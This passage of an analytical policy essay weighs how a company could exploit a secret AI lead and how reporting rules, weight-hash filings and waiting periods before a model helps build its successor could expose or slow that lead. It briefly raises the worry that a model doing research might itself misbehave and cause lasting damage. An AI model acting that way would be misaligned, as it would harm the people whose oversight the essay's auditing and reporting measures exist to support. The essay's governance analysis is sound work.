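Gaining influence takes longer because the people being influenced still think and meet at human speed. Chan and colleagues mention targeted persuasion of key decision-makers as one danger of secret access to the best systems. Products can earn money within weeks, but selling the model ends the secrecy.

Weapons and factories take longest. AI may design them quickly, but Chan and colleagues note that the owner still has to run physical experiments and set up supplies of specialised materials. The most ambitious military use would be to neutralise another country's nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews fears that a far superior AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or design a leak-proof missile defence. It also cites the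 political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat even efforts designed by a superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to make any advantage brief. A missile defence would also take years to build, and satellites could see the construction.

The leader must therefore keep its work secret for as long as it takes to gain the lead and then use it. Suppose using it means building a weapon, which takes two years. If research runs four times as fast, the leader needs 16 months to gain a 49-month lead, and 40 months in total. At ten times the speed, the total is still 29 months, because building the weapon takes just as long. For a cyberattack that takes a week, almost all of the time goes into gaining the lead, so faster research shortens the whole project. Very fast research therefore makes secrecy much more useful for cyberattacks than for conquest.

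### What a head start does in RAND's model

Sytsma models two competing economies to test what happens after a temporary head start ends. The model tracks the gaps between leader and follower in the quality of their AI (*x*), how widely they have deployed it (*z*), and how much hardware they have to run it (*h*). Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, so zero means they are equal.

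dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, which widens each gap for a set period and then fades. Each λ is a gap's effect on its own growth, so a gap tends to close if its λ is negative and reinforces itself if its λ is positive. The other terms connect the gaps. The leader learns how to improve its AI from wider deployment (β), better AI encourages wider deployment (ρ), and an income gap, *y*, pays for more hardware (μ). Deployment cannot get far ahead of hardware, and τ sets how strongly a hardware shortage limits it.

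The most important number is λ₁, the technology feedback, which ranges from −0.30 to 0.50 a year. The top of the range (0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, rounded down) assumes a fourfold speed-up in the leader's software progress. The research behind that assumption gives a range of three to six times. The same calculation gives 0.88 for a sixfold speed-up and 0.18 for a twofold one.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, 500 times for each combination of head start and investment speed. Each run simulated 20 years.

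| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but less than 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
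| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme dominance more common. When investment was fast, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold income gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. But the gap closed in 20 to 24% of runs regardless of the length of the head start. With 500 runs per setting, chance could explain differences that small.

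This result follows from the design of the model, so the length of a secret lead may still matter to whether it lasts. Sytsma classifies a run as closing or widening from its feedback values, and draws those values independently of the head start. In equations like these, a longer head start moves the two sides further apart but does not change whether the gap then grows or shrinks. In reality, a company might use a longer head start to stop leaks or to finish automating its research, and either could turn a shrinking gap into a growing one.

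The chosen ranges also account for much of the divergence. λ₁ is drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive, meaning that technology is self-reinforcing, in about 62.5% of runs. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁. More than three-quarters of the runs with a positive λ₁ reached that gap, compared with about 5% of the others. If the range stopped at 0.18, only 37% of runs would have a positive λ₁, and those values would be smaller. Sytsma chose wide ranges to explore what could happen, so the percentages are not real-world probabilities.

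Even with self-reinforcing technology, the income gap took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold, so a few months of secrecy would cover only the start of the leader's rise to economic dominance. Sytsma also simulated a strong package of measures by the follower, such as limits on the leader's chips and supply chains, that began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Without self-reinforcing technology, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs that would otherwise have reached one. With self-reinforcing technology, it worked in only 12%. Starting much earlier raised that to about a quarter, but a follower can't start early if it doesn't know about the lead.

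### How often a laboratory would have to report

Between one report and the next, a leader can gain (*m* − 1) months of old-pace progress for every month that passes.

| Leader's speed-up factor | Hidden gain between yearly reports | Between quarterly reports | Between monthly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 4 | 36 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 108 months | 27 months | 9 months |

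To limit its hidden gain to three months of progress at the old pace, a company would have to report every quarter if research ran twice as fast as before, every month if it ran four times as fast, and every ten days if it ran ten times as fast. The time spent preparing a report adds to the delay. METR worked on its assessment of Anthropic for 11 weeks, which is tolerable at today's pace. At ten times the old pace, a company could gain almost two years of old-pace progress before the assessors finished.

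Present rules fall far short of this. Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting either covers the internal use of AI for research poorly or doesn't specify what companies must measure. They want companies to give governments and outside auditors standard figures, including the share of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which training becomes more efficient. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would start with audited reports of how much computing power each company uses for AI research, safety research and serving customers. These figures suit frequent reporting because a company can collect them automatically and they reveal little about its methods.

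Any reporting interval fixed in law could soon be too long if research accelerated. A better rule would require a report whenever a company finishes a significantly improved model, so reports would become more frequent as progress sped up. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a way to enforce this. Before using a new version of a model, the company would file a hash of the model's weights with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights without revealing them. The auditor would then know when the model existed, even if the public didn't.

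### Waiting before a model builds its successor

A law could also slow the feedback loop itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) for limits that would prevent AI models from building their own successors without human intervention. The limits would restrain Anthropic along with other companies. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises as far too short.

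The wait would delay progress less than one might expect, because research continues with the previous model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A 14-day wait would postpone these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used a model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so the two analyses are not independent.

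By comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15% cap on the computing power a company uses for capabilities research would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The cap would therefore slow a laboratory much more than the waiting period would.

The waiting period could still considerably weaken a secret lead. Anthropic's staff probably work with models six to eleven weeks ahead of the public ones. If the company kept releasing models on its present schedule, a wait of 60 to 90 days would remove most or all of that advantage for research, since each model would be public by about the time Anthropic could use it to develop the next one. If the company stopped releasing its models, it would lose two or three months at each step, but its lead would keep compounding in secret.

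Another gap in the proposal is that it restricts only the use of a model to improve future models. During the wait, the owner could still use the model for cyber operations, where a short lead is most dangerous. annawang's stricter version would ban every internal use except safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would close the first gap by making companies release the model. Under this amendment, no model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. A company could still spend as long as it liked on safeguards before the release. Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust its monitoring enough to let strangers use a model, it shouldn't trust that model to design a more powerful one.

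This argument is strong if the worry is that the model itself will misbehave, because doing research gives it more opportunities to cause lasting damage. It is weaker if the worry is misuse. A model that helps anyone who asks to design a biological weapon is too dangerous to release, but it might be reasonably safe for a few vetted researchers to use. Patel's rule would stop its owner from using it even for AI research until its safeguards were strong enough for public release.

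The amendment would do more than any report to expose a hidden lead, because outsiders could test the model themselves. But a foreign laboratory could also use the new model for its own research at once, while the company that made it had to wait three months. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do advanced AI research. That would help, but much of this research is ordinary programming, which a model cannot easily distinguish from other work, and a rival could still distil the model's general abilities from its answers to harmless questions. The rule would work much better among companies under the same law than against a competitor abroad.

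### Whether disclosure helps rivals

The same objection applies to reports, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for redacting METR's best evidence. If a company published the training methods behind its speed-up, it would give away much of its lead. If it said only that its research now runs four times as fast as in 2025, rivals would learn that such a pace is possible but not how to reach it. That kind of news mattered a great deal after Hiroshima, when the Soviet bomb programme was still small. It would probably change the plans of the leading AI companies much less, because they are already spending tens of billions of dollars to automate research. Companies can give detailed evidence to auditors and governments instead of publishing it, although each additional reader is another person a spy could recruit.

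The leader loses time as well as information during a waiting period. If American companies waited two months and Chinese companies didn't, the American lead could shrink by up to two months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that Chinese progress would slow too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, and that the lead of a few months in research is secondary. A report or a short wait doesn't give China any of that computing power, but the advantage would shrink if export controls failed.

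Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. That seems right for a wait of two or three months, but the US lead would not cover the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires. A slowdown that long would need an agreement with China.

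Secrecy and disclosure could each make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two countries could each enter a crisis believing they were ahead. Regular reports would make that mistake less likely. But Rendall and colleagues also think a state would be most tempted to risk war if it became evident that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion, and a report that research had suddenly become ten times as fast could provide that evidence.
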